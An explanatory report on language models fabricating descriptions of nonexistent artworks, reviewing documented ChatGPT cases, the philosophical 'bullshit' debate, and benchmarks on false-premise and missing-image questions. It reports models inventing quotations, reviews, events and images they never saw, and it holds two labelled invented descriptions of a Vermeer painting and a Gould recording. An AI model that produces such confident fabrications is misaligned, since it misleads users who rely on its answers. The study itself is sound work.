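# How ChatGPT describes artworks that do not exist, and why the descriptions seem plausible

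## What it means to fabricate an artwork

ChatGPT has often described paintings, recordings and other works that nobody ever made when users asked about them, and similar programs have done so too. The descriptions tend to be short, fluent essays that give a date, materials, a history of ownership and some interpretation, like a museum label or the notes to a record. They can be worded exactly like a correct answer about a real work.

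People who write about artificial intelligence usually call this *hallucination*. OpenAI researchers defined it in 2025 as when a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", a definition Wyatt quotes in *Output first*, a talk on how philosophers should classify such text. That definition covers false answers of every sort, while *fabrication* means only invented content stated as fact. Fabrication can concern a real work, as when an answer gives a real painting an imaginary former owner, or a *nonexistent work*, meaning one that nobody made, as distinct from one that is lost, obscure or unknown to the model.

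Several of the clearest published examples come from the first months of 2023. OpenAI has since replaced the models that produced them several times, so they show what the problem looked like early on but not how often it occurs now.

### How a language model writes

ChatGPT runs on a *language model*, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for each token that could follow the text so far, which includes the user's question. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff, the next word after "The dog barks at the" might be "cat" or "postman".

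For a question *q* and an answer consisting of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the single steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how well a token fits the tokens before it, but not whether the sentence is true. The model still often produces true sentences, because people have written "The capital of France is Paris" far more often than "The capital of France is Berlin."

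The probabilities come from two rounds of training. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. *Post-training* then turns the model, which would otherwise just continue documents, into an assistant that answers questions. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of indifference to truth in language models, describes this method as widely used to fit models to human preferences and values.

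Neither round of training leaves the model with a list of works to look up. A *catalogue raisonné* is such a list, recording all the known works of one artist, and a *discography* records a performer's recordings with their dates, labels and catalogue numbers. The text of some of these may well have been used in pretraining, but it remains only as an influence on probabilities, spread over a vast set of numbers. Someone who searches a catalogue for a title and doesn't find it has reason to doubt that the work exists. A model without a search tool can't make that check. Fisher contrasts generation with retrieval, noting that the output need not occur anywhere in the training text and that a lack of supporting evidence there does not always prevent a false sentence. Many assistants can now search the web before answering, and when they do, they can check whether a work exists.

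### Two invented works

The following paragraph describes *The Glass Merchant*, an invented painting attributed here to the Dutch painter Johannes Vermeer (1632–1675). The description is an example written for this report, not output from ChatGPT.

> *The Glass Merchant* (c. 1662–64) is an oil painting on canvas by Johannes Vermeer. It shows a dealer in a fur-trimmed jacket holding a green-tinted goblet up to the light from a window at the left, while a young woman at a carpet-covered table waits for his verdict. Vermeer painted her blue sleeve with natural ultramarine and the rims of the glasses with small dots of lead-tin yellow. The picture probably passed through the Amsterdam sale of 1696 and entered a private collection in The Hague in the nineteenth century. Scholars have interpreted the fragile glassware as a symbol of vanity and of Delft's trade with Venice.

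No Vermeer titled *The Glass Merchant* is on record. The real Vermeer with the closest title is *The Glass of Wine*. ColourLex's *Johannes Vermeer, The Glass of Wine* dates it to 1658–60 and lists it as an oil on canvas, 67.5 by 78.5 centimetres, in the Gemäldegalerie in Berlin, with natural ultramarine in the blue of a curtain. So Vermeer did use the pigment in the illustration, and there was a sale of his pictures in Amsterdam in 1696. The details about *The Glass Merchant* itself are wrong because there is no painting for them to describe, so nobody can say how many years off its date is or what colour the sleeve should have been.

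A musical counterpart would be a studio recording of Chopin's four Ballades by the Canadian pianist Glenn Gould (1932–1982). Again as a constructed illustration:

> Glenn Gould recorded Chopin's four Ballades for Columbia Masterworks in New York in 1967, taking the G minor at a strikingly slow tempo and using almost no pedal. The album divided critics on its release, though many pianists now hear it as a bracing corrective to the Romantic tradition.

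Gould left no such album. Gramophone's *Glenn Gould* lists Chopin among the composers whose solo music he did not record. That is slightly too strong, because a July 1970 recording of him playing Chopin's Third Sonata survives, but it is not evidence that he recorded the Ballades. He did record Brahms's four Ballades, on a disc reviewed in Gramophone's *Brahms Ballades; Rhapsodies, Op 79*.

### Five ways for an answer to go wrong

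A false answer can be about a real artwork or a nonexistent one. There are at least five possible situations, and what counts as a good answer depends on which one applies.

In the simplest case, ChatGPT invents the whole work. A writer for the music magazine FMQ asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a piece of classical music composed by artificial intelligence, and it recommended *Symphony for a Better World* by Aiva. FMQ's *Playlist* points out that this symphony does not exist. Aiva, however, is a real program for composing music, and it did produce an orchestral piece called *Symphonic Fantasy in A minor: I am AI*. The article is undated, but the version number places it in ChatGPT's first years.

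*Bernini, Raphael and (very) artificial intelligence*, an article in The Art Tribune that appears to date from early 2023, judging by the events it mentions, describes a similar case. Asked about the Italian sculptor Gian Lorenzo Bernini, ChatGPT (the article does not name the version) credited him more than once with the tomb of Louis XIV at Versailles. Bernini made no tomb for Louis XIV; he died in 1680, thirty-five years before the king. When the questioner objected, ChatGPT apologized and gave new information that was often just as wrong.

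It is not always easy to establish that a work is invented. In a February discussion on a listeners' forum, *ChatGPT on Classical Music*, Mapman (2023) asked ChatGPT for music by scientists. The results included a Sonata in D major for Two Pianos by the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, supposedly dedicated to his wife. Mapman could not easily find any trace of it. A failed search is weaker evidence than absence from a complete catalogue, but it is still good evidence for a figure as famous as Mendeleev.

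ChatGPT can also fabricate events in artists' lives. To test it, the photography writer Colberg (2023) made up a lawsuit by the American artist Robert Rauschenberg against Andy Warhol and asked ChatGPT about it. He describes the test in *Very convincing nonsense*, a newsletter of 16 March, but does not say which version he used. The reply was convincing enough that he checked whether he had accidentally described a real lawsuit. Both artists had faced separate copyright suits, but neither had sued the other.

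ChatGPT's answer to his next question wrongly described a real work. Rauschenberg made *Automobile Tire Print* in 1953 by having the composer John Cage drive a Model A Ford in a straight line over twenty sheets of paper, which Rauschenberg had glued together and laid in the road outside his Manhattan studio. Colberg wanted a more nonsensical question this time, and ChatGPT answered with an account of a live performance with a goat. Colberg remarks that a goat walking across a canvas would hardly leave a tyre print. The title and artist were right, so a reader who checked only that the work existed would have found it and might have looked no further.

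ChatGPT can also misdescribe works that exist. Mapman asked for a comparison of Carl Nielsen's Fifth Symphony with one that ChatGPT called Josef Suk's Second, a real piece known as *Asrael*. ChatGPT said that Nielsen's symphony has one movement and Suk's has the usual four, but Nielsen's has two and Suk's has five. It also didn't mention the motto theme that runs through *Asrael*. What it wrote about lush orchestration and nostalgia would fit many symphonies of the period.

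ChatGPT can also attribute a real work to the wrong artist. In the same answers that credited Bernini with the royal tomb, it also credited him with the Trevi Fountain in Rome and the church of Saint-Pierre-de-Montmartre in Paris. The fountain exists, but its architect was Nicola Salvi. Only the name needs correcting, and an otherwise accurate description of the water and the statues could stand.

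Some works are lost, or were planned but never finished. Beethoven's Tenth Symphony exists as sketches, from which the musicologist Barry Cooper assembled a hypothetical first movement in the 1980s. A later project, Beethoven X, used artificial intelligence to help produce a third and fourth movement, which the Beethoven Orchestra Bonn performed and recorded. Saying flatly that there is no Tenth would therefore be almost as misleading as describing four completed movements. Lost paintings by Vermeer raise the same difficulty, since old documents mention pictures that nobody can now produce. Mapman's list of music by scientists included Borodin's unfinished Third Symphony under the alternative title "Polovtsian Dances", confusing it with dances from his opera *Prince Igor*.

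The remaining possibility is a real work that the model has learned nothing about. The philosopher Daniel Little published *Confronting Evil in History* in October 2022, when ChatGPT ran on a model whose training text, by his account, ended in 2021. Little kept asking ChatGPT about the book and described the replies in *ChatGPT makes stuff up* (2023). In January 2023 he received a surprisingly detailed summary. In later weeks ChatGPT replied that it had no information on such a book, which might have come out after its training data ended. On 23 March it gave a summary again, and when Little asked for quotations, it supplied five, with page numbers, in a plausible academic style. None was in the book, and ChatGPT attributed one to page 97, although the book has only 68 pages.

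The summaries are harder to judge than the quotations. Little's earlier work had been published, so a model with some exposure to his ideas could make a fair guess about the content of a new title, but it could not guess the exact wording of a sentence on a given page. Little also found fabrications about a book from 2020, which the training text could have covered. ChatGPT supplied three reviews of it, each attributed to a suitable scholar and journal, and none of them existed.

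Little's experience helps show how a model should reply instead of writing an essay. In the intervening weeks he got an *abstention*, a reply that declines to supply the requested facts. Only an admission of ignorance was right in his case, because his book existed and denying that would have been false, whereas it would be true to say that *The Glass Merchant* does not exist. A model without search cannot look up whether a work exists, so abstention is the safer reply in both cases.

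### Fiction, lies and honest mistakes

Fisher distinguishes fabrication from fiction by what the user requested. She calls a straightforward question about matters of public record a fact-seeking prompt, and the reply to it can be assessed as true or false. A reply to a request for a story cannot, because the user neither wants nor expects reliable information. The paragraph on *The Glass Merchant* would therefore be acceptable, with the same wording, if a novelist had asked for a description of an imaginary Vermeer.

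A question can be a request for facts even if it contains a false assumption. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such incident. ChatGPT replied that it happened in the summer of 1992, during a visit to the countryside, and that photographers were there and Major emerged soaked and smiling. In November it answered the same question by saying that there was no documented incident of the kind. Fisher at first took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its output, but the two replies could have differed by chance, and she adds that other users were still getting false accounts from the same or similar prompts.

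Fabrication also differs from a hoax, which involves a plan to deceive, though the products can look alike. In 1998 the novelist William Boyd published a biography of Nat Tate, an American painter who had never lived, and David Bowie helped present it to an art-world audience in New York. Boyd knew Tate was fictional and wanted his guests to believe otherwise, though the truth came out within days. When the blogger at timboucher.ca asked ChatGPT for real hoaxes from art history, it gave him invented ones, including an abstract movement called "Zebraism" that someone had supposedly slipped into the record as a social experiment. Nothing in that exchange suggests that ChatGPT had a plan to deceive him.

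On the usual philosophical definition, to lie is to state something one believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. A false description of an artwork is therefore not enough to show that ChatGPT lied, because there must also be evidence that it believed otherwise. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt held in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986) that a person cannot lie without thinking that he knows the truth. A column in The Irish Times (2023) quotes him on this and goes further, claiming that chatbots have no convictions about anything, including the difference between a lie and a fact.

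Fabrication is more similar to honest error, but honest errors like these have a source. A guidebook writer who copies a wrong attribution from an older guidebook has been misled by that book, and a model that repeats a widespread misattribution makes a similar mistake. When a model describes a nonexistent work, there is usually no such source, just as no earlier text placed *The Glass Merchant* in The Hague.

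### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

The common names for fabrication each suggest a cause. *Hallucination* suggests faulty perception, but a model answering a typed question about a Vermeer is not perceiving a picture. *Confabulation*, a term from psychology, means filling a gap in memory without intending to deceive, which seems a better fit for an invented provenance. Both words still imply a departure from normal operation, and critics of these terms reasonably object that the model follows the same procedure for a false paragraph on *The Glass Merchant* as for a true one on *The Milkmaid*.

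Since 2022, some writers have preferred a blunter word for the output of chatbots, "bullshit". Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, list six publications that use the word in roughly Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter pays it no attention. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he adds that bullshit need not be false, but that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". A paper by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) set off most of the later debate.

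1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker who produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT's makers designed it to continue a text in a likely and convincing way. True continuations are often likely ones, so the output is more accurate than chance, but accuracy is not the aim.
3. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it has none. If it has none, then it has no intention to convey truths.
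4. If it does have intentions, they reflect its design, and so they aim at convincing text and not at accurate text.
5. Either way ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of what it produces, and its output is bullshit.

Hicks and his co-authors call this *soft* bullshit. *Hard* bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They argue, more tentatively, that ChatGPT produces this too. Training selects for text that could pass as an ordinary conversational partner's, and if a function that arises by selection can count as an intention, then ChatGPT intends to seem like something with beliefs and aims of its own. They also anticipate the objection that a rock is indifferent to truth as well. They answer that a rock produces no text, while ChatGPT is designed to produce what look like speech acts.

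The main objection to the word "bullshit" is that indifference requires a mind, and whether language models have minds is unsettled. Fisher allows, for the sake of argument, that merely lacking an attitude might be enough, but first asks whether a language model is a speaker that says anything at all. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but we do not accuse either of talking carelessly. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* presents a similar objection, that applying Frankfurt's account to language models is a category error because the account presupposes an agent capable of knowledge, which they are not. Magnus and colleagues record a common view that assertion requires both a belief and an intention to communicate it, and note that some philosophers think advanced chatbots may have states that are at least somewhat belief-like.

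Fisher's remedy is to drop the mental vocabulary. She defines *mindless bullshitting* as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without assessing that content for truth or falsity. The constructed Gould paragraph would qualify if a model had produced it by unconstrained prediction, but not if the system had first checked a discography, even a bad one. People who rely on poor sources are likewise mistaken without being bullshitters. This definition seems to me the most useful one here because it depends on the procedure that produced the text, which can be inspected, rather than on the system's character.

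Others would judge whether an output is bullshit by the text alone. Wyatt describes three objections that David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) raise to the argument of Hicks and his co-authors. First, "wholly indifferent" is misleading because developers now tune models for correctness, and these models appear to track truth to some extent. Second, the comparison with a human bullshitter treats the model too much like a person, since the human could have cared about the truth and it is contentious whether a model could. Third, the argument makes every output bullshit, including a good one. Wyatt gives the example of a model's report that identifies real flaws in a draft article. Hardly anyone would call that report bullshit, though it is natural to use the word for a list of five articles that do not exist. He does not consider these objections decisive, and suggests that a more sophisticated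 account of how the text is produced might survive two of them. He proposes instead that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it fails to further any of the inquiry's aims. By that standard, an invented album is bullshit when offered to someone trying to find out what Gould recorded, because it does not help them do so.

Looking at the text is practical because researchers can count its features. *Machine Bullshit* reports, for four models, the share of responses that contain empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims or paltering (misleading people with true statements). The illustration about *The Glass Merchant* is full of unverified claims, and its last sentence is a fair example of empty rhetoric.

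*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) takes much the same position as Hicks and his co-authors, on the ground that "there is no algorithm for truth" in a language model. As evidence, it reports that GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview, all later than the ChatGPT of early 2023, produced plausible but untrue references when asked for the standard academic ones on a technical subject. This shows that the behaviour persisted in those models, but not that they are indifferent to truth, because a system that tracked truth imperfectly would also invent references some of the time. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, goes further than the other critics and argues that the case for the label has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge also finds that the earlier replies, including Fisher's and Gunkel and Coghlan's, answer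 that case only in part or not on its own terms.

I think the premise about design is the weakest of the five. It describes pretraining well, but it is less accurate about post-training that rewards correct answers. There is also now evidence that models have an internal signal of whether a name is familiar, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in the system bears on whether an answer is likely to be true.

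## How a question that assumes the work exists shapes the answer

Someone who asks "What does the lighting in *The Glass Merchant* convey?" assumes that the painting exists, while someone who asks "Does *The Glass Merchant* exist?" does not. Philosophers and linguists call such an assumption a *presupposition*. One test for a presupposition is whether it remains when the sentence is negated. Someone who says "The lighting in *The Glass Merchant* does not convey calm" still assumes that the painting exists.

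The question about existence can be fully answered with "no", but any direct answer to the question about lighting, whether it mentions calm or secrecy, describes the light in a particular painting. If there is no such painting, that answer is wrong, and ChatGPT has to dispute the questioner's assumption to reply correctly.

People seldom question the assumptions behind a remark in conversation. In "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979), the American philosopher David Lewis compared the assumptions that speakers share to the score in a ball game, which changes as play goes on. If a remark requires an assumption that the speakers don't yet share, listeners normally adopt it on the spot, and the remark becomes acceptable. Lewis called this *accommodation*. When a colleague says she is late because her car broke down, hardly anyone asks whether she owns a car. Lewis held that accommodation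 happens only within limits and that a listener can block it by objecting.

ChatGPT has sometimes followed the same pattern, as when it told Fisher about John Major's fall into a pond. Here, a model "accepts" a presupposition only in the sense that its reply continues as though the presupposition were true.

### PhantomBench

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (June 2026) measured how much the form of a question matters. They asked language models several kinds of question about the benchmark's 62,411 terms and names for things that do not exist.

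They made each item from pieces of real ones. For the 36,901 technical terms from medicine, science and law, they replaced half the words of a real term with other words, some of them spliced from two words. *Nuclear chemistry* became *entermolecule chemistry*, from *enteric* and *macromolecule*. For the 25,510 names of events, places and creative works, they joined a common phrase to a rarer one from the same category. Examples include a conference called *Methods in Intelligent Human* and a *Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival*.

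Jung and Gonen then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and other text. They tried four capitalization patterns and discarded any candidate that occurred even once. They acknowledge that some of the remaining items may exist, and the collection stops in 2023.

The filter probably also made the test easier in one respect. *The Glass Merchant* is ordinary English, so a collection that large very likely contains the phrase, in which case the filter would have removed it. The creative works that got through include *Rock The Great Crime* and *You Are My Heart Places*, which are much odder than the title of a believable lost Vermeer. In a small check, two readers rated the invented names significantly less specific than rare real ones (2.64 against 3.62 on a five-point scale), but their plausibility ratings did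 not differ significantly.

Jung and Gonen asked four basic types of question, about existence, meaning, date and place. For a creative work, these could be "Is X a real thing?", "What is X?", "When did X debut?" and "Where would one find X?" They counted every answer except an abstention as a fabrication. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the answers, and its classifications agreed well with those of four people on a sample of 120 answers.

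The study tested 21 models. Six of them, the core models, answered questions about the whole collection. These are small, freely downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Their average fabrication rate was 16.2% on questions about existence and 33.4% on questions about meaning, so the rate about doubled when the question was no longer one that could be answered with a simple "no".

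The table gives fabrication rates in per cent. The core-model averages for dates, places and creative works are calculated from Jung and Gonen's published figures for each model.

| Models and items | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six core models, all items | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |
| Six core models, creative works and places | 18.1 | 29.4 | 23.9 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, terms | 2.83 | 35.00 | 2.26 | 15.75 |
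| Gemini 2.5 Pro, names | 29.33 | 28.59 | 33.25 | 36.17 |
| GPT-OSS 20B at low reasoning effort, terms | 4.06 | 54.77 | 55.01 | 72.68 |
| GPT-OSS 20B at low reasoning effort, names | 4.68 | 61.51 | 56.18 | 80.39 |

The averages combine models with very different fabrication rates. Across all four types of question, Gemma 3 12B fabricated answers 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. When asked where an event called the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave "North Tarrytown train disaster" as another name for it.

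Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate when the user's question assumes that something exists. The figures mostly support this, but the assumption cannot be the only cause. "When did X debut?" assumes X exists at least as firmly as "What is X?", yet the core models fabricated less often when asked about dates than when asked about meanings. Llama 3.1 8B even fabricated less often on dates (1.4%) than when asked whether X exists (10.0%).

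How tightly a question constrains its answer may also matter. A question about a date calls for a specific date, but many different sentences could pass as an account of what something means. Jung and Gonen suggest this explains why questions about a term's origin, its uses and its relation to other terms also produced more fabrication than questions about date and place. They asked these three types of question only about terms. If they are right, "What does its lighting convey?" is close to the worst question to ask about an invented painting, because it assumes the painting exists and leaves the answer almost completely open. This is an extrapolation, since PhantomBench has no questions about interpretation.

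Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model from Google, showed the effect most clearly on terms, where its fabrication rate rose from 2.83% for questions about existence to 35.00% for questions about meaning. On names, the two rates were nearly the same, at 29.33% and 28.59%. It treated nearly three in ten invented names as real even when the question was whether they existed. The result for names is more relevant here because *The Glass Merchant* is a name. Asking first whether a painting exists is a sensible precaution, but a "yes" from a model that has not looked anything up is weak evidence.

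The benchmark includes no model that ran ChatGPT. The closest model it includes is GPT-OSS 20B, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. It writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. At its low reasoning setting, it fabricated on 4.68% of the questions about whether a name was real, 61.51% of those about what the name meant, and 80.39% of those about place. More reasoning seemed to help, since the rates were lower at the medium setting, but there the model often ran out of room before it reached an answer, and the rates cover only the answers it finished.

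There are other reasons not to apply these percentages to a conversation with ChatGPT today. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and several generations have followed them. They answered without web search, which Jung and Gonen say often helps commercial assistants abstain. Only 441 of the 62,411 items are creative works or places, and the benchmark does not separate the two. Within that group, the core models differed even in the direction of the effect. Gemma 2 9B's rate rose from 3.4% on existence questions to 27.0% on meaning questions, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell slightly, from 7.0% to 5.7%.

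Abstentions were not always accurate either. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found that 11, or 17.2%, contained a false claim about something related. A reply such as "I know of no Vermeer called *The Glass Merchant*", followed by a description of another Vermeer that doesn't exist, would count as an abstention in their figures.

### Questions about a missing picture

A model that describes *The Glass Merchant* cannot look the title up, which partly excuses the mistake. Researchers can avoid this problem by using one of the many current models that accept images as well as text, and asking it about "this painting" without attaching anything. The question then assumes that the user has supplied a picture. The model needs only its own input, and no knowledge of art history, to reject that assumption.

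Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues ran this experiment in *Mirage*, published in March 2026. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, including medicine, science, geography and art. They sent every question as text alone, without mentioning that the image was missing. Another model, GPT-5, then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The researchers counted a reply that did neither as a *mirage*, a confident description of an image that the model never received.

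The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. One question, asked with no image attached, was "To which art movement does this painting belong?" Gemini 3 Pro answered that it belonged to the Proto-Renaissance, described figures with volume and weight and shading on their robes, and identified the picture as Giotto's *Entry into Jerusalem* of about 1305. Giotto did paint that fresco, in Padua, so a reader who looked it up would find a real work that fits the description quite well. To catch the error, the reader would have to notice that the image was missing.

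Different models also gave incompatible answers to the same question, which is hard to explain unless they made the pictures up. When asked to identify the celestial object in an image, one model described Mars, another Saturn and another the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro counted ninety-eight people in a nonexistent photograph of a crowd.

Small additions to the prompt made mirages more common. When the researchers repeated the test with an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", a kind of instruction evaluators often use, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction presupposes that there is visual evidence, which reinforces the false assumption already in the question. Ordinary chat applications produced fewer mirages than the direct connections that developers use, perhaps because the companies had added safeguards, but writing "Number of attachments: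 1" in the message brought the rate back up.

Asadi and colleagues use "hallucination" for cases where the model fills in unsupported details within a valid situation, as when it invents a citation for a real essay, and "mirage" for cases where the situation itself is false. A description of *The Glass Merchant* resembles a mirage in this respect, but the comparison leaves out the user's part. A question about "this painting" or "the lighting in *The Glass Merchant*" introduces the false situation before the model responds.

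### Telling the model that the image is absent

If the false presupposition affects the reply, removing it should change the reply. Asadi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1 on three published sets of multiple-choice questions about images, two biomedical and one covering academic subjects generally. They left out the images in both conditions. In the first, they did not tell the model that the image was missing. In the second, they did, and told it to take its best guess and explain its choice.

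GPT-5.1 chose fewer correct answers on all three sets when it was warned that the image was absent. On the general set, it scored lower with the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. These scores count correct answers, not mirages, so they don't measure how much the warning reduced invention.

A model can do well on such questions without the pictures because the wording of the questions and answer options contains many clues. On the largest of the three sets, GPT-5.1 answered 877 of 2,000 questions correctly without images, where random guessing among five options would give about 400. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the two conditions put the model into different modes. In their account, the model relied cautiously on obvious clues in the text when told to guess, but with no warning it behaved as though there were an image, and this somehow let it use subtler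 patterns in the questions.

The paper presents this as an interpretation. It does not identify the internal mechanism that produces mirages, and it calls for experiments that examine or alter the model's internal activity. Besides changing the presupposition, the warning asked for a guess and an explanation, and either request could also have affected the choice of answer. A better comparison would have stated that the image was absent and left the other instructions unchanged. The paper's comparison also covers only one model.

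In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues studied the mechanism behind mirages in open models, whose internal activity researchers can record. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from this activity whether a reply is a mirage. They reported their main results for two models.

The researchers also studied replies to questions that came with an image, since a model can ignore an image it has been given. The reply alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so they compared it with the same model's reply without the image. They labelled the original reply mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in very similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model had said it could not answer when asked without the image. They also paraphrased every question four times and looked for cases in which one wording led to a mirage and another did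 not. They found enough of these to build a dataset, so a light rephrasing that kept the meaning could change whether the model produced a mirage.

On these matched cases, a simple probe of the models' main internal pathway was correct up to 75% of the time in one model and 72% in the other, against 50% by chance. A classifier given only the words of the replies was generally less accurate. Probes that used the difference between activity with and without the image reached 97% in the best case. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

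The probes worked best on a set of radiology questions that people could rarely answer without the picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model internally forms something like a false image and answers from it. In the other, it answers from the text alone, because the question makes some answer likely. They describe this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is correlational. Only the text explanation applies directly to *The Glass Merchant*, since a user who asks about a painting by title may not have sent a picture.

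Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a mathematical account of why mirages occur. Ordinary training examples pair a question *q* with an image *v* that matches it and an answer *a*. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on what the model writes when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that would be likely for such a question:

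P(a | q, no image) = ∫ P(a | q, v) P(v | q) dv ≈ P(a | q, v*)

Here v* is the most likely image, and the approximation is good if v* is much more likely than the rest. According to this theory, the reply about Giotto is roughly what the model would have written about a picture typical of questions on art movements. But the theory assumes the averaging, which nobody has observed inside a model.

### OpenAI's own missing-image test

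OpenAI had published a similar test seven months before the Mirage study, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and reported a much lower rate for GPT-5. It removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often its models answered anyway. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the launch announcement both give a rate of about 87% for o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model, and about 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. The announcement describes the failures as confident answers about images that did not exist.

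Several differences between the tests could explain the gap between the 9% rate and the average above 60% in a study that included GPT-5.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by removing important content, such as an image, from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The CharXiv test was therefore similar to what the model had practised. The test also used only charts, and a question about a particular line on a chart may make it more obvious that the image is missing than a question like "What is the common name of this plant?" does.

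The settings and the scoring also differed. OpenAI's figure is for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, whereas Asadi and colleagues also tested some models with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. OpenAI counted replies it classified as deceptive, while Asadi and colleagues counted every reply that failed to mention the missing image or express doubt. Determining how much each difference matters would require running both sets of questions on the same version under the same rules.

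Another result in the system card suggests the improvement was fairly narrow. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are unanswerable, badly formed or missing necessary information, GPT-5 abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, against 44% for o3. That is a much smaller gain than the fall from 87% to 9% on missing charts. A question about the lighting in a nonexistent Vermeer has a false premise, which makes it more like those in AbstentionBench than a question about a chart that failed to upload.

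### Is it reasonable to accept the premise?

One could defend accommodation on the grounds that most people who ask about a painting are asking about a real one. An assistant that demanded proof that *The Milkmaid* exists before discussing it would be tiresome, and one that denied the existence of every title it did not know would often be wrong, as it would have been about Little's book. Training that rewards answers over abstentions also encourages accommodation.

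Experiments confirm that models that question premises also reject some valid ones. In PhantomBench, the models that abstained most often on nonexistent things also tended to abstain more on real ones. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when an image was blank or did not match the question, which reduced the rate of mirages on such inputs from 45–88% to 3–18%. But one model, trained four times, also wrongly declined to discuss between 3.5% and 25% of good images, depending on the run. Even the lower rate would annoy a regular user, and at 25% most people would stop using the assistant for pictures.

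The argument from frequency is weak, however, because it ignores other information the model has about whether a premise is true, such as whether it recognizes the title. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every 1,000 questions about paintings name one that doesn't exist. Accepting every premise would then be right 99% of the time. But if the model recognizes 98% of the real titles and wrongly recognizes 5% of the invented ones, it would fail to recognize about 20 real titles and between nine and ten invented ones. Roughly a third of the unrecognized titles would be inventions, so accepting every premise would be a poor policy for those questions, though it is sensible for questions in general.

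The proportion of unfamiliar titles that are real would vary by artist. Vermeer left fewer than forty accepted paintings, and people have written about all of them at length, so a title missing from a model's broad training data is suspect. A little-known pianist may have made dozens of recordings that hardly anyone has written about, so an unfamiliar album is much more likely to be real.

The defence is weaker for the missing-image tests. Most people who write "this painting" have attached an image, but that is irrelevant when the input contains none. A person who received the same message by email would assume an image was attached only until they looked for it.

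The difference between question types in PhantomBench also counts against the defence, though less decisively. GPT-OSS abstained on more than 95% of the invented names when asked whether they were real, but described most of them when asked what they were. This suggests that it had some information against the premise that they were real and did not use it. But people usually ask "Is X real?" when they have some doubt, so the wording may make a denial more likely, whatever the model has learned about X. Cautious models also tend to abstain on real things, which fits that explanation.

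The most important objection to this defence, which applies even when the premise is true, is that accommodation adds to the conversation only what the speaker took for granted. A listener who accepts that a colleague has a car does not then describe its colour and previous owner. Someone who accepted that there was a Vermeer called *The Glass Merchant*, and knew nothing more about it, would not know what its lighting conveyed. Little's book was real, but the five quotations from it were still invented. So the defence can justify "I don't know that painting", or a provisional discussion of how Vermeer generally used light, but not a description of a green goblet held up to a window.

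Some replies avoid most of the harm whether or not the work exists. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions they collected into five kinds, which include admitting uncertainty, asking for more context and suggesting that the user meant something with a similar name. If ChatGPT said it did not recognize *The Glass Merchant* and asked whether the user meant *The Glass of Wine*, it would help someone who had misremembered a real Vermeer and do little harm if *The Glass Merchant* existed. Their categories also include replies that decline to give the requested detail but still treat the thing as real, such as by saying that it has no particular date. Since these count as abstentions, the published fabrication rates somewhat understate how often models accept a false premise.

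Replies like these are useful only if the model produces them for the right titles. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, Jung and Gonen found that how often models abstained on nonexistent things correlated strongly with how often they abstained on rare real things (0.755), and much less with how often they abstained on common ones (0.322). Models seem to treat an invented name much like a rare real one, which would make sense if the reply depends on how familiar the name is rather than on whether the thing exists.

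## How a model tells a familiar name from an unfamiliar one

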